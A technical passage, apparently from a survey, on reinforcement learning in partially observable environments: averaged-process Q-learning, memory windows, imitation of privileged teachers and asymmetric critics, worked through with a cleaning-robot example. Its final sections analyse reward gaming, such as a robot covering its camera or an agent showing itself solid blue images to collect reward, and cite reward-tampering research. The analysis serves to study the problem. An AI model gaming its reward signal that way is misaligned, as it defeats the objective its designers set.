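These equations give the optimal values of an ordinary MDP whose states are the agent states. Its rewards and transitions are averages over the hidden states, weighted by how often each occurred while the agent was collecting data. Q-learning solves this averaged process exactly, but the process differs from the real environment. Singh and colleagues derived the equations for agents that use only the latest observation, and Sinha and Mahajan give the version for any agent state.

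### A robot with a covered lens

Suppose something has permanently covered the cleaning robot's lens, so every reading is "no mess". The robot works in the same office at every step. It either does nothing or cleans, which carries the usual penalty of 0.2. It then earns 1 if the office is clean. Between steps, a clean office becomes dirty with probability 0.1. The office starts clean with probability 0.5, and the discount factor is 0.9. During training, an inspector supplies the true reward, but the robot does not keep it in memory.

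| Policy | True value $J$ |
|---|---|
| See the office and clean whenever it is dirty | 9.72 |
| Clean at every second step | 8.47 |
| Clean with probability 0.8 at every step | 8.07 |
| Always clean | 8.00 |
| Never clean | 2.63 |

A robot that cannot see but keeps the full belief does best by cleaning at every second step. The same robot without memory does best by cleaning with probability 0.8, which again beats both deterministic policies.

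Q-learning does not find this policy, and what it does find depends on the data. If the robot cleans with probability $q$ during training, the share of steps that begin with a clean office is

$$c = \frac{0.9\,q}{0.1 + 0.9\,q}$$

The robot has only one agent state, with some value $V$, so the two learned values are $c + 0.9V$ for doing nothing and $0.8 + 0.9V$ for cleaning. It learns to clean only if $c$ is below 0.8.

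Cleaning more often during training lowers the robot's estimate of the benefit of cleaning. With $q = 0.2$, $c$ is 0.64, so the robot learns to clean at every step. It correctly predicts a total of 8.00. With $q = 0.5$, $c$ is 0.82, so the robot learns never to clean. It predicts a total of 8.18 but gets 2.63.

The reward was the true one throughout, so the error comes entirely from the agent state. Part of the error arises because $\zeta_\mu$ describes the office under the behaviour policy, and the office changes once the robot switches to the learned policy. The rest arises because the averaged process draws the hidden state afresh at every step, so the office is clean with probability 0.82 however long the robot has neglected it. Cleaning therefore has no lasting benefit in the averaged process, and the robot has no reason to give up reward to do it.

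Retraining on newer data does not solve the problem. The learned policy switches at $q = 0.44$. A robot that never cleans, apart from a little exploration, learns from its data always to clean. Once it always cleans, it learns from the new data never to clean, so neither deterministic policy is the one learned from its own data. Kaelbling and colleagues mention in their survey that even simple environments can make Q-learning oscillate, and that estimating a model of the observations has the same problem, because each new policy changes the transition probabilities the agent has just measured.

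Sinha, Geist and Mahajan (2024), in *Periodic agent-state based Q-learning for POMDPs*, ran this kind of comparison on a problem with six hidden states, two observations and two actions. The agent responded only to its latest observation. Three behaviour policies took the first action with probabilities 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8 after one observation, and 0.8, 0.5 and 0.2 after the other. With the algorithm, task and reward unchanged, the policies that Q-learning extracted from the three sets of data had true values of 0.0, 1.064 and 2.633, the last being the best that any deterministic policy using only the latest observation can achieve.

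### Policies that change with time

In an MDP, an agent with an endless task can do as well as possible using the same rule at every step. The covered robot, however, does better by alternating between cleaning and doing nothing than by following any fixed rule. Sinha and colleagues exploit this with a version of Q-learning that keeps a separate table for each step of a repeating cycle. In their six-state problem, the best cycle of length two has a value of 6.793, compared with 2.633 for the best fixed rule.

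Even with the extra tables, the learned policy depends on the data. Two behaviour policies that also alternated produced learned cycles worth 6.793 and 0.532, and a third that tossed a fair coin at every step produced a policy worth 1.064. What the covered robot learns also depends on how it behaves during training. If it cleans with probability 0.8 on even steps and 0.05 on odd steps, it learns the optimal cycle. If the probabilities are 0.9 and 0.1, the office is clean more than 80% of the time at both points of the cycle, and the robot learns never to clean.

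When an agent cycles through a sequence of rules, a longer cycle is not always better. Sinha and colleagues describe an endless row of cells in which one action earns 1 and moves the agent forward, while the other loses 1 and sends it back to the start. The correct action changes from cell to cell, but the agent sees only the cell's colour, which is one of two. A perfect agent has a value of 10, and the best fixed deterministic rule has a value of 4.02. The best cycle of length nine reaches 9.61, but the best cycle of length ten reaches only 8.81. A longer cycle is guaranteed to be at least as good only if its length is a multiple of the shorter one's.

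A designer who knows the model can plan instead of using trial and error. Sinha and Mahajan describe an approach that treats the designer's choice of rules as a separate decision problem with no observations. The designer tracks the joint distribution of the hidden state and the agent state, and uses it to pick the rule for each step. They prove that randomness is again unnecessary if the rule may change with time. The method finds the best policy for a given agent state, but the computation is feasible only for very small problems.

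Many practical systems use random policies, partly because they add a bonus for randomness to the reward, which encourages exploration. Sinha, Geist and Mahajan (2025), in *Convergence of regularized agent-state-based Q-learning in POMDPs*, prove that Q-learning with such a bonus also converges, to the solution of the averaged process with the bonus included. The learned policy then takes each action with a probability that rises with its learned value:

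$$\pi(a \mid z) = \frac{e^{\beta Q(z,a)}}{\sum_{a'} e^{\beta Q(z,a')}}$$

A smaller $\beta$ means a larger bonus. With $\beta = 10$ and data from $q = 0.5$, the covered robot would clean at 45% of steps, because the two learned values are almost equal. That policy has a value of 7.72 instead of 2.63. The bonus prevents a small error in the learned values from causing a large error in behaviour, but it also changes the learner's objective a second time.

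### How much memory is enough?

A natural improvement is to keep the last few observations and actions instead of one observation. Kara and Yüksel (2021), in *Convergence of Finite Memory Q-Learning for POMDPs*, prove that Q-learning on such a window converges if the hidden state settles into a single long-run distribution $\pi^*$ under the behaviour policy and the agent keeps visiting every combination of window and action. They also show that, in the limit, the agent acts as if it had started every window with the belief $\pi^*$ and updated it by Bayes' rule with the window's contents.

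The loss therefore depends on how quickly a belief forgets its starting point. Let $L_t$ be the expected distance between two beliefs that use the same window of data from time $t$ onwards, one starting from the correct belief and the other from $\pi^*$, under whichever policy makes that distance largest. If no single step costs more than $c_{\max}$, the learned policy's expected cost exceeds the optimal cost by at most

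$$\frac{2\,c_{\max}}{1-\gamma}\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t L_t$$

When the lens is uncovered, the cleaning robot's starting belief quickly loses its effect. Starting beliefs of 0.5 and 0.9 become 0.82 and 0.98 after one "no mess" reading, and 0.95 and 0.99 after two. A "mess" reading can keep them apart longer, at 0.11 and 0.53, which is why the bound uses an average. A single cleaning sets both beliefs to 1. Kara and Yüksel give conditions under which $L_t$ shrinks exponentially as the window grows, so that a modest window gets close to the optimum.

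An agent does badly on some tasks if it forgets early observations. Sinha and colleagues (2024) analyse a T-shaped maze in which the agent learns at the entrance whether the goal is up or down at the far end, then walks through a corridor of $2n$ cells that look the same. A fixed rule based on a sliding window fails unless the window covers more than $2n$ steps, because otherwise the agent has lost the clue by the time it needs it. The window must therefore grow with the corridor, even though the clue is a single bit.

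Sinha and Mahajan state the convergence theorem for any agent state that the agent can update step by step, including the internal state of a neural network with memory. All these theorems assume that the behaviour policy stays the same or repeats in a fixed cycle during training. Most practical learners instead shift towards the actions that currently look best. The proofs do not apply to that case, in which the covered robot never settles.

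### Shortcuts that lose information the agent has

An agent can also keep the full belief and then plan badly with it. QMDP, a method that Littman, Cassandra and Kaelbling described in 1995, first solves the problem as if the state were visible. This gives a value $Q_{\text{full}}(s,a)$ for each action in each state. The agent then takes the action with the highest average value under its belief:

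$$a = \arg\max_a \sum_s b(s)\, Q_{\text{full}}(s,a)$$

The calculation takes account of today's uncertainty but assumes that all of it will be gone after one step.

In the tiger problem, an agent that could see the tiger would earn 10 at every step, for a total of 100 with a discount factor of 0.9. QMDP therefore values the future from the next step on at 0.9 × 100 = 90, whichever action it takes now. The actions differ only in their expected immediate reward, which is −45 for opening a door at random and −1 for listening. QMDP listens until a door is safe with probability above 0.90. The optimal policy opens a door at the same point, but this is a coincidence, because QMDP assigns no value to the information gained by listening and chooses it only for its higher expected immediate reward.

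Suppose the agent can also take a "wait" action that changes nothing and reveals nothing. Waiting has an immediate reward of 0, so QMDP ranks it above listening at every belief. The agent's belief stays at 0.5 and it waits forever, always expecting 90 and never earning anything, although listening would earn about +4 per round before discounting. QMDP works well when uncertainty resolves whatever the agent does, but it fails when the agent has to give up immediate reward to gain information.

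Another shortcut replaces the belief with a single estimate of each option's value and chooses the option with the highest estimate. Even if every estimate is right on average, the highest one tends to be too high, because an overestimated option is more likely to rank first. Smith and Winkler named this effect in *The Optimizer's Curse* (2006).

Suppose ten options have true values drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, and each estimate adds an independent error with the same distribution. The estimates then have variance 2. The highest of ten draws from a standard normal distribution averages 1.54, so the highest estimate averages 1.54 × √2 = 2.18. Since half of the variance is error, the true value of the option with that estimate averages 1.09.

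The remedy is to shrink each estimate towards the average before comparing. If the true values have mean 0 and variance $v$, and an estimate $x$ has error variance $\sigma^2$, the mean of the belief about the true value is

$$\mathbb{E}[\text{value} \mid x] = \frac{v}{v+\sigma^2}\,x$$

In the example, this halves every estimate, and the winner's expected value becomes the correct 1.09. The bias disappears because the mean already accounts for the data, so using the same data to choose cannot introduce a new error.

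When all estimates are equally noisy, shrinking them corrects the forecast but doesn't change the choice, so the curse causes disappointment without reducing $J$. When the noise is unequal, shrinking can also change the choice. An estimate of 2.0 with an error variance of 3 shrinks to 0.5, while an estimate of 1.5 with an error variance of 0.25 shrinks to 1.2. An agent that compares raw estimates takes the first option and gets 0.7 less on average than it would from the second. Shrinking also requires the right prior. If the agent in the ten-option example believed that the true values had a variance of 4, it would still expect 1.74 from an option worth 1.09.

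### Learning a better summary

In their survey, Kaelbling and colleagues saw memory as the only way for an agent to act well across a wide range of partially observable environments. Designers usually give the agent memory by using a recurrent neural network, which updates an internal state after every step and learns during training what to keep. Training the network to predict rewards or values does not guarantee that it keeps enough information, so it helps to measure what is missing.

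Sinha and Mahajan measure the agent state against an information state, which predicts rewards and its own next value as well as the full history does. An agent state that does this approximately is an approximate information state. Let $\varepsilon$ be the error in predicting the reward and $\delta$ the error in predicting the next agent state, each taken at the worst possible history and averaged over time with discounting. If $\pi$ is the best policy for the approximate model and $V$ the value function of that model, then

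$$J^*_{\text{hist}} - J(\pi) \le \frac{2}{1-\gamma}\left[\varepsilon + \gamma\,\delta\,\kappa(V)\right]$$

where $J^*_{\text{hist}}$ is the best value achievable from the full history. The factor $\kappa(V)$ measures how much $V$ varies between agent states. If $\delta$ adds up the absolute differences between the predicted and the true probabilities, $\kappa(V)$ is half the gap between the highest and lowest values. The bound applies directly to Q-learning, because its averaged process is one such approximate model.

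For the covered robot, $\delta$ is zero because a summary that never changes is perfectly predictable, so all the error is in the reward. With data from $q = 0.5$, the robot predicts a reward of 0.82 for doing nothing, but the right prediction after long neglect is close to zero. This makes $\varepsilon$ about 0.56 and the bound 11.1. The actual loss is 8.47 − 2.63 = 5.84. No policy in this problem can earn more than 10, so the bound shows only that the summary is bad.

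The two errors are more useful as training signals. Sinha and Mahajan report that adding a weighted sum of $\varepsilon^2$ and $\delta^2$ to the training loss of a recurrent Q-learner significantly improved its performance in the larger and more complicated tasks of MiniGrid, a set of grid-world navigation problems. A similar addition helped an actor-critic method, which adjusts a stochastic policy directly using learned values. Such a method still follows the gradient of the averaged process rather than that of $J$, so better memory narrows the gap between the two but does not close it.

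Learning a good summary can also take an impractical amount of data. *Sample-Efficient Reinforcement Learning of Undercomplete POMDPs* (Jin, Kakade and colleagues, 2020) proves that for any learning algorithm, there are POMDPs with only a handful of states and observations where the number of attempts needed grows exponentially with the length of the task. These POMDPs resemble combination locks, in that the observations don't show whether the agent's actions so far were correct. With two actions and 31 steps, the algorithm needs on the order of $2^{30}$ attempts, or about a billion.

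Jin and colleagues also identify a large class of problems that an agent can learn from a reasonable amount of data. These problems have at least as many observations as states, and no two different mixtures of states produce the same observation probabilities. The cleaning robot's camera meets these conditions, since it shows "no mess" with probability 0.9 in one state and 0.2 in the other. A camera with a covered lens would not, because its observation probabilities would be the same in both states. Their algorithm needs few samples for these problems, but it may still take a very long time to compute each policy.

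### Detecting missing memory

The error $\varepsilon$ is hard to measure without a model, because it compares the agent's prediction with the best prediction from the full history. Allen and colleagues (2024) proposed a test that needs only the agent's own experience. It compares two ways of learning the value of a fixed policy. One, called TD(0), adds the next reward to the current estimate for the next agent state. The other averages the total rewards that followed each visit to an agent state. Intermediate methods mix the two using a parameter $\lambda$, which is 0 for TD(0) and 1 for averaging. The lambda discrepancy is the difference between the values learned with two settings of $\lambda$.

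An example from Singh and colleagues shows why the methods disagree. An agent lands at random in one of two rooms that it can tell apart. Each room leads, without a reward, to its own corridor, and the two corridors look identical. The corridor behind the first room gives a reward of 2, and the one behind the second gives none. TD(0) assigns the corridors a common value of 1, so it gives both rooms the value $\gamma$. Averaging the observed discounted returns gives the first room $2\gamma$ and the second 0. The two methods differ by $\gamma$ in each room, and the difference vanishes if the agent remembers which room it came from.

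Allen and colleagues prove that the discrepancy is zero in every MDP and almost always non-zero in a broad class of POMDPs. They also train a recurrent agent to reduce it, by giving the agent two value networks with different settings of $\lambda$ and penalising the difference between their estimates. In their experiments, this agent often did significantly better than one with a single value network.

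A discrepancy of zero does not prove that the memory is good enough. The covered robot, an exception to the general rule, has only one agent state, so both methods give that state the value $\rho/(1-\gamma)$, by the identity that Singh and colleagues used to justify average reward. The discrepancy is therefore zero, even though the robot cannot tell whether its office is clean. The test detects aliasing when observations on either side of the aliased states reveal a difference, and this robot has no observations.

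### When poor memory changes the task

A lack of memory can also make an agent infer the wrong task. *Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning Under Partial Observability* (Jeen, Bewley and Cullen, 2025) studies agents that train on recorded behaviour without rewards and receive their task only afterwards, as a small set of examples labelled with rewards. The agent infers the task by multiplying each reward by a learned description of the state in which it occurred and averaging the results. It must then act on the task without further training.

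Jeen and colleagues separate two failures by feeding noisy observations to different parts of such an agent. Noise in the part that predicts the effects of actions makes the agent misjudge its situation. Noise in the part that describes the rewarded states makes it infer the wrong task, so even perfect control would optimise the wrong objective. Each failure reduced the reward that a simulated walking robot earned.

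Their remedy gives each part its own recurrent memory of the last 32 steps. They tested it on three simulated robots, with noise added to the observations or with each observation missing one time in five. In further tests, they changed the robots' mass and damping without telling the agent, sometimes to values outside its training range. Agents with recurrent memory outperformed memory-free agents trained on the same kind of data.

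## What happens when training uses the true state but the policy cannot see it?

A simulator computes the full state at every step, so the state is already available during training. An engineer who trains a walking robot in simulation can give the learning algorithm exact positions and velocities, as long as the finished policy needs only the robot's own sensors. Researchers call this extra data privileged information. It can make a good history-based policy much easier to find, but it does not change which one is best.

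*To Distill or Decide?* (Song, Rohatgi and colleagues, 2025) describes how far seeing the state during training can reduce the number of attempts needed to learn. In some POMDPs the last $L$ observations and actions reveal the state, but a learner that never sees the state may still need a number of attempts that grows exponentially with $L$, much as in the combination-lock problems described earlier. Cai and colleagues (2024) published an algorithm that uses the state during training, and the number of attempts it needs grows only polynomially with the size of the problem.

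Designers use privileged information in two main ways. They can train a teacher that sees the state, then train the policy to imitate the teacher. Or they can let the policy learn from rewards with the help of a critic, a value estimator that sees the state. The agent doesn't need the critic after training, so it doesn't matter that the critic's input is no longer available.

### Copying a teacher that sees the tiger

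In the tiger problem, a teacher that can see through the doors always opens the prize door and earns 10. It never listens, because listening would reduce its reward by 1 and tell it nothing new. A student that copies this teacher starts each game without knowing where the tiger is. The teacher opens the left door in half of the games and the right door in the other half, so the student matches it most closely by opening a door at random. The student's expected reward is −45, and it never listens either, so it does no better in later games. An agent that listened until it had heard the tiger behind one door two more times than behind the other would gain about 4.0 per door opened.

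Weihs, Jain and colleagues (2020), in *Bridging the Imitation Gap by Adaptive Insubordination*, call this difference between teacher and student the imitation gap. Imitation usually minimises cross-entropy, which measures how badly the student's action probabilities predict the teacher's choices. They prove that the best match is the teacher's average action. If the student's own behaviour generates the training data, this average uses the student's belief:

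$$\pi_{\text{student}}(a \mid h) = \sum_s b(s)\, \pi_{\text{teacher}}(a \mid s)$$

The formula contains no rewards, so it gives no more weight to a mistake that loses 100 units of reward than to one that loses 1. The student matches the teacher's average action instead of maximising its own return.

The gap can also appear when the agent does not need to gather information. Suppose the cleaning robot reads its camera once and copies a teacher that cleans only dirty offices. It cleans 18% of the time after "no mess" and 89% of the time after "mess", because those are the probabilities it assigns to the office being dirty. This policy is worth 0.77, while the best policy with one reading is worth 0.81. Even always cleaning, whatever the camera shows, is worth 0.80.

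Weihs and colleagues' remedy, ADVISOR, adjusts how much the student imitates the teacher in each situation. It trains a second copy of the policy purely by imitation. The worse this copy predicts the teacher's action, the less the student imitates the teacher and the more it learns from rewards. The weight on imitation is $e^{-\alpha d}$, where $d$ is the distance between the teacher's action probabilities and the copy's, and $\alpha$ sets how quickly the weight falls as $d$ grows.

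"Bridging the Imitation Gap by Adaptive Insubordination" compares 15 training methods on 13 tasks. In Poisoned Doors, the agent chooses among four doors. One needs a ten-digit code and gives a reward of 1. Of the other three, one gives 2 and two give −2, and only the teacher knows which is which. The student should therefore enter the code, but a student that imitates the teacher picks among the three risky doors at random, for an expected reward of −0.67. In another task, the agent has to cross a grid without stepping into lava. A harder version uses a smaller grid but leaves the agent in the dark until it presses a switch. The teacher can see in the dark and never presses the switch, so the student can't learn to press it by imitation.

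| Training method | Poisoned Doors | Lava, lights on | Lava, in the dark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rewards only | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Imitation only | −0.59 | 0.88 | 0 |
| Imitation and rewards, without ADVISOR | −0.17 | 0.94 | 0 |
| ADVISOR | 1 | 0.96 | 0.80 |

Imitation is very useful when the student can see the lava, where learning from rewards alone fails, but it is useless in the dark because the student needs an action that the teacher never demonstrates. Imitating first and switching to rewards later does not solve this, because the student must then unlearn the teacher's habits and discover the right behaviour by chance.

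The advantage was smaller in realistic 3D buildings. When the goal was a set of coordinates, agents trained with ADVISOR reached it in 88.2% of attempts, compared with 79.0% for those trained with rewards alone and 76.7% for those trained with imitation alone. When the goal was a type of object, training with rewards alone did slightly better than ADVISOR (31.6% against 29.9%), although ADVISOR agents learned faster early on.

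### When imitation is good enough

Copying works well if the student can nearly always tell what state it is in. Song and colleagues measure this with the decodability error $\varepsilon_t$, the average probability that the most likely state under the student's belief is wrong at step $t$. If total reward lies between 0 and 1, a student that averages the teacher's actions under its true belief satisfies

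$$J(\text{teacher}) - J(\text{student}) \le 2\sum_t \varepsilon_t$$

For the cleaning robot with one reading, $\varepsilon$ is 0.15, so the bound is 0.30. The actual shortfall is 0.90 − 0.77 = 0.13. No student can reach the teacher's value of 0.90, but a small bound also guarantees that the student is close to the best history-based policy.

Whether the error stays small depends on how random the environment is. Song and colleagues analyse a model in which each observation has a small probability $\delta$ of being misleading and otherwise identifies the state. If actions have predictable effects, the student can soon identify its state from the accumulated observations, and its total loss is at most proportional to $\delta$, however long the task. If the state instead changes completely at random at every step, earlier observations are useless and the student risks an error each time. The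 gap between its behaviour and the teacher's can then grow in proportion to $\delta$ times the number of steps. Learning from rewards is easy in that extreme case, because the task is a series of unrelated one-step problems.

Song and colleagues' experiments with a simulated walker, dog and humanoid fit this pattern. Each student acted on the last three frames of observations. When movements were predictable, students did best on all three tasks if the teacher corrected them while they acted, and they learned faster than agents trained on rewards. When random noise was added to the humanoid's and dog's movements, learning from rewards generally improved relative to learning from the teacher as the noise increased. More frames did not help the student but sometimes helped the agents trained on rewards.

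When the students' environment had a noise level of 0.2, some teachers trained with more noise produced better students than the teacher trained at that level. The margin was wide for the humanoid and small for the dog. A teacher trained with more noise may act more similarly in similar states, so a student that confuses those states would make less serious mistakes. The advantage disappeared when the students' environment had no motor noise.

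### Critics that see the state

With a critic, the policy learns from rewards, so the objective is $J$ again. An actor-critic method increases the probability of actions that lead to high returns, using the gradient

$$\nabla J = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t \gamma^t\, Q(h_t, a_t)\, \nabla \log \pi(a_t \mid h_t)\right]$$

$Q(h,a)$ is the expected return after taking action $a$ with history $h$. A common variant replaces $Q(h,a)$ with the one-step score $r_t + \gamma V_{t+1} - V_t$, where $V$ is the critic's estimate of future return.

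The return depends on the agent's future actions as well as the state, and those actions depend on the agent's history, so a critic given only the state can misjudge an action's value. Suppose the critic in the tiger problem receives only the tiger's true position and assigns the same value $v$ to both positions. Listening doesn't move the tiger, so it scores $-1 + \gamma v - v$. Waiting, which reveals nothing, scores $\gamma v - v$. The updates therefore favour waiting over listening, which is the mistake QMDP makes.

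*Unbiased Asymmetric Reinforcement Learning under Partial Observability* (Baisero and Amato, 2021) proves that the problem is general. Two histories can lead to the same belief but different behaviour, and so to different returns. Averaged over that belief, a state-only critic's values are the same for both histories, so the critic is wrong about at least one of them and generally biases the gradient. Often a state has no single correct value for the critic to learn, because the mix of histories that lead to it changes over time. In the tiger problem, for example, an agent has heard nothing at the start, but a few steps later, in the same state, it may be ready to open a door.

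A critic that sees both the history and the state avoids the bias. By the definition of an average,

$$V(h) = \sum_s b(s)\, V(h,s)$$

Suppose the agent has a lead of two and is about to open the door it thinks is safe. If we ignore later games, the critic's value is 10 if the agent is right and −100 if it is wrong. The agent is right with probability 0.97, so these values average 6.7, the correct value for its history. The same argument applies to $Q$, so the expected gradient is exactly $\nabla J$.

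Baisero and Amato tested the critics on eight navigation tasks, with 20 runs for each configuration. In the two Heaven-Hell tasks, the agent must visit a priest to learn which branch of a fork is right, then take that branch. Only agents whose critic received both history and state learned to do this. That critic gave the fork a higher value after a visit to the priest, a distinction that a state-only critic cannot make. The state-only critic was competitive in one of the eight tasks. In the others it failed, led to a worse policy or became unstable.

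The true state gives the critic no information that the policy gradient needs, since the history value $V(h)$ is already the right quantity. Baisero and Amato conjecture that the state helps because the critic then doesn't have to learn a good summary of the history. In theory, a state sampled from the agent's belief would work as well as the true one.

*A Theoretical Justification for Asymmetric Actor-Critic Algorithms* (Lambrechts, Ernst and Mahajan, 2025) explains more precisely why a critic that sees the true state helps agents with imperfect memory. A critic that sees only the agent state learns from an averaged process, as Q-learning does. In the earlier example of two rooms leading to identical corridors, a critic that also sees which corridor the agent is in learns the correct value of each room, even with TD(0).

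Lambrechts and colleagues prove bounds on the critic's error for linear critics and a fixed rule for updating the agent state. When the critic has no access to the true state, the bound includes an aliasing term, which grows with the distance between the belief based on the agent state and the belief based on the full history. When the critic has access to the true state, this term vanishes from both this bound and their bound on the policy's performance. However, another term in the performance bound may increase, because the critic's values now vary with a state to which the policy cannot respond. Training with this critic also does not give the policy more memory. The performance bound compares the policy with the best policy for the same agent state, which may still be far worse than the best policy for the full history.

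### Keeping the teacher within reach

A teacher can also adapt to what its student is able to copy. Li, Xie and Lu (2025) train the two together in *Guided Policy Optimization under Partial Observability*, calling them the guider and the learner. In each round, the guider acts with access to the state and improves its policy using rewards. The learner then imitates the guider, after which the guider resets its policy to match the learner's.

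The reset matters even in a game with only two doors and no way to listen. The prize is equally likely to be behind either door, but it is worth 2 on the left and 1 on the right. A fully trained teacher always opens the correct door, so its student opens one at random and earns 0.75 on average. The best policy that cannot see the prize always opens the left door and earns 1 on average.

Suppose instead that the guider and learner both start by opening the left door half the time. Because the left prize is larger, the guider's first update might raise this probability to 0.60 when the prize is on the left, but lower it only to 0.45 when it is on the right. The learner copies the average, 0.525, and the guider resets to 0.525 in both cases. Repeating this moves the learner towards always opening the left door. Because the guider's updates are larger when the prize is larger, the learner gets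 information about rewards that it would lose by imitating a fully trained teacher.

Li and colleagues prove that, if every step is exact and the guider can represent any policy, the learner's updates match those of a standard method that learns directly from rewards. In practice, they only keep the guider close to the learner, by penalising the distance between them or stopping updates that would increase it. They usually train the learner on rewards as well.

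On 28 robot-control tasks with hidden velocities and various levels of sensor noise, the version that stops updates generally did best, followed by the version with a penalty and then an agent that learned from rewards with a privileged critic. Methods with a fully trained teacher did well on only two of the simulated robots and got worse quickly as the noise increased. The ranking was similar on 15 memory tasks, with exceptions. On a hard counting task, both versions did worse than ordinary learning from rewards because the learner's memory could not keep the necessary information and the limit on the guider was loose enough to let it behave in ways the learner could not imitate.

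### True rewards with estimated states

Combining true and estimated quantities can also destabilise a critic. *Data-assimilated model-informed reinforcement learning* (Ozan, Nóvoa and colleagues, 2025) trains an agent to calm a simulated chaotic flow using a few noisy sensors. A Kalman filter estimates the full state using 50 copies of a flow model, and the agent acts on the average of the copies. The reward penalises the size of the flow and the effort of controlling it.

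The simulator could supply this reward from the true flow, but Ozan and colleagues report that this destabilised the critic whenever the estimated flow, on which it based its values, differed from the true one. They mention this in one sentence and show no measurements of it in the main text. The critic probably became unstable because the same estimate can come with different true rewards, which it cannot predict. If the critic had the full belief, these differences would average out to the correct expected reward $\rho$, but it has only an average of 50 copies, which omits how much the copies disagree.

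Ozan and colleagues therefore compute the reward from the estimate too. This makes the critic's inputs and rewards consistent, but it changes the objective. If the estimated flow at some point is 0 and the error is normally distributed with variance 1, the estimated penalty is 0, although the true flow has an average size of about 0.8. An agent could in principle raise this reward by moving the estimate closer to 0 without calming the true flow.

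Their experiments showed little sign of this. They evaluated the agents on the true flow, where three noisy sensors were enough for an agent with the filter to do about as well as one with complete, noise-free observations. An agent without the filter needed at least eight sensors, even without noise. In the test episodes they show, the estimate quickly converged to the true flow, so the estimated and true rewards were almost the same.

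## Can a reward on observations stand in for a reward on states?

Ozan and colleagues had access to the true flow and still rewarded their agent on an estimate of it. Outside a simulator, designers rarely have that choice and must compute the reward from sensor readings. How well such a reward can replace one defined on states depends on how much information the reward function receives. If it receives only the latest observation, there may be no way to assign rewards that leads to the right behaviour. A suitable reward always exists when the function receives the whole history, but finding it can be as hard as solving the original problem.

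### Rewards on the latest observation

In *What You See Isn't Always What You Want*, Turner (2019) imagines an ideal judge who looks at an image from the agent's camera, thinks for as long as necessary, and returns the rating that a moral and intelligent person would give. Even this judge cannot rate a completely black image, because good and bad states of the world can both produce it. Similarly, a picture of people dying might be real or an excellent fake.

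The designer can still assign a reward to each image, but has to choose the rewards for their effect on behaviour. Suppose the designer rewards blue pixels to get the agent to look at blue objects. If the agent can find a way to show itself a solid blue image forever, it will earn more by doing that. Otherwise, the same reward may work well. Turner concludes that a reward function can be called aligned only in combination with an environment, and that there might be no suitable image-based reward for a farsighted agent.

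The cleaning robot is a case where none exists. Suppose the robot earns $x$ for a "no mess" reading and $y$ for a "mess" reading, where $x$ and $y$ can be any numbers, including negative ones. With the usual penalties, the three actions are worth

$$\begin{aligned}
\text{do nothing:}&\quad 0.55x + 0.45y\\
\text{clean:}&\quad 0.90x + 0.10y - 0.20\\
\text{cover the camera:}&\quad x - 0.05
\end{aligned}$$

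Covering beats cleaning by $0.10(x-y) + 0.15$, which is positive whenever $x$ is at least $y$. Doing nothing beats cleaning by $0.35(y-x) + 0.20$, which is positive whenever $x$ is below $y$. One of these conditions always holds, so no choice of $x$ and $y$ makes cleaning the best action, although it is the best action for $J$.

The result depends on the environment, as Turner argues. If the penalty for covering the lens were 0.30 instead of 0.05, a reward of 0.8 for "no mess" and 0 for "mess" would work. Cleaning would then be worth 0.52, covering 0.50 and doing nothing 0.44. Raising the "no mess" reward to 0.9 would leave cleaning ahead of covering by only 0.01, and raising it to 1.1 would make covering best again.

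Turner expects the problem to persist if the reward function grades the last few observations together, unless the number of observations is very large, but to ease if the observations are rich. For the cleaning robot, two readings are enough to make cleaning the best action. Suppose the robot acts once and the camera then takes two readings with independent errors. The reward is 0 if both show "no mess", 2 if exactly one shows "mess", and −2 if both do. Cleaning is worth 0.14, covering the lens −0.05, and doing nothing −0.15. The reward works because a working camera in a clean office sometimes makes a mistake, so its two readings can disagree, whereas a covered lens always gives the same reading. Nobody would arrive at this reward by asking how good the pictures look, since it is highest when the readings contradict each other.

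The remedy stops working if a covered camera makes the same errors as an uncovered one. Suppose a covered camera shows "mess" at random one time in ten, just as an uncovered camera does in a clean office. Cleaning and covering then produce the same readings with the same probabilities, so any reward computed from readings alone has the same expected value for both, however many readings it uses. Since covering carries the smaller penalty, it has the higher expected total under any such reward.

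Turner's argument does not apply when the agent and the reward function can see the full state. It also does not cover methods that grade whole sequences of observations, such as learning from human comparisons of video clips. A commenter on the essay describes an agent that is supposed to collect blue blocks and earns reward for seeing blue. This reward might work if the agent can only move blocks, but not if it has a brush and blue paint.

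Another commenter suggests defining the reward on the agent's internal model of the world. The designer would have to identify good states in the model and make the model accurate, but would no longer need to work out which sequences of observations lead to good outcomes. Turner asks whether this could produce an agent that fills the world with real diamonds. The commenter admits that a slightly wrong definition of "diamond" could lead a powerful optimiser to produce something very strange that its model classifies as diamonds, and suggests that the agent should track its uncertainty about what counts as a diamond.

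Turner no longer endorses the essay. He now thinks rewards shape what an agent learns during training and do not specify its goal. The calculation for the cleaning robot still holds, because it concerns which action earns the most reward, whether or not a trained agent finds that action.

### Rewards on the whole history

A history contains the agent's actions as well as its observations, so a history-based reward can distinguish cleaning from covering even when the camera cannot. One such reward reproduces the true objective exactly. If $h$ is the history up to and including the latest action and observation, the reward is the expected state reward given that history:

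$$r_{\text{hist}}(h) = \mathbb{E}[R \mid h]$$

Its expected discounted total is $J(\pi)$ for every policy $\pi$, by the same averaging argument as for the belief reward $\rho$.

For the cleaning robot, the reward before penalties is:

| Action | Reading | $r_{\text{hist}}$ |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | Either | 1 |
| Do nothing | "No mess" | 0.82 |
| Do nothing | "Mess" | 0.11 |
| Cover the camera | "No mess" | 0.50 |

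After penalties, cleaning is worth 0.80, doing nothing 0.50 and covering 0.45, as under $J$. The judge in the first section credited a covered camera with 0.82 because it assumed the robot had done nothing. With the robot's action as an input, the judge would have credited it with only 0.50.

Calculating $r_{\text{hist}}$ requires the starting odds, the effects of each action and the camera's error rates, which is everything the robot would need to solve the problem itself. If the designer gets any of these wrong, the wrong action can have the highest average reward. Suppose offices actually start clean 95% of the time, but the designer uses the table above. Doing nothing has a true value of 0.95 but an average score of 0.72, so the robot cleans instead, because cleaning scores 0.80.

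A suitable history-based reward can also be defined without probabilities whenever some deterministic policy reliably does the task, as Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2021) show in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*. This reward depends on every action and observation so far. It is 1 as long as all the actions match what that policy would have done and 0 after the first deviation, so following the policy earns the maximum.

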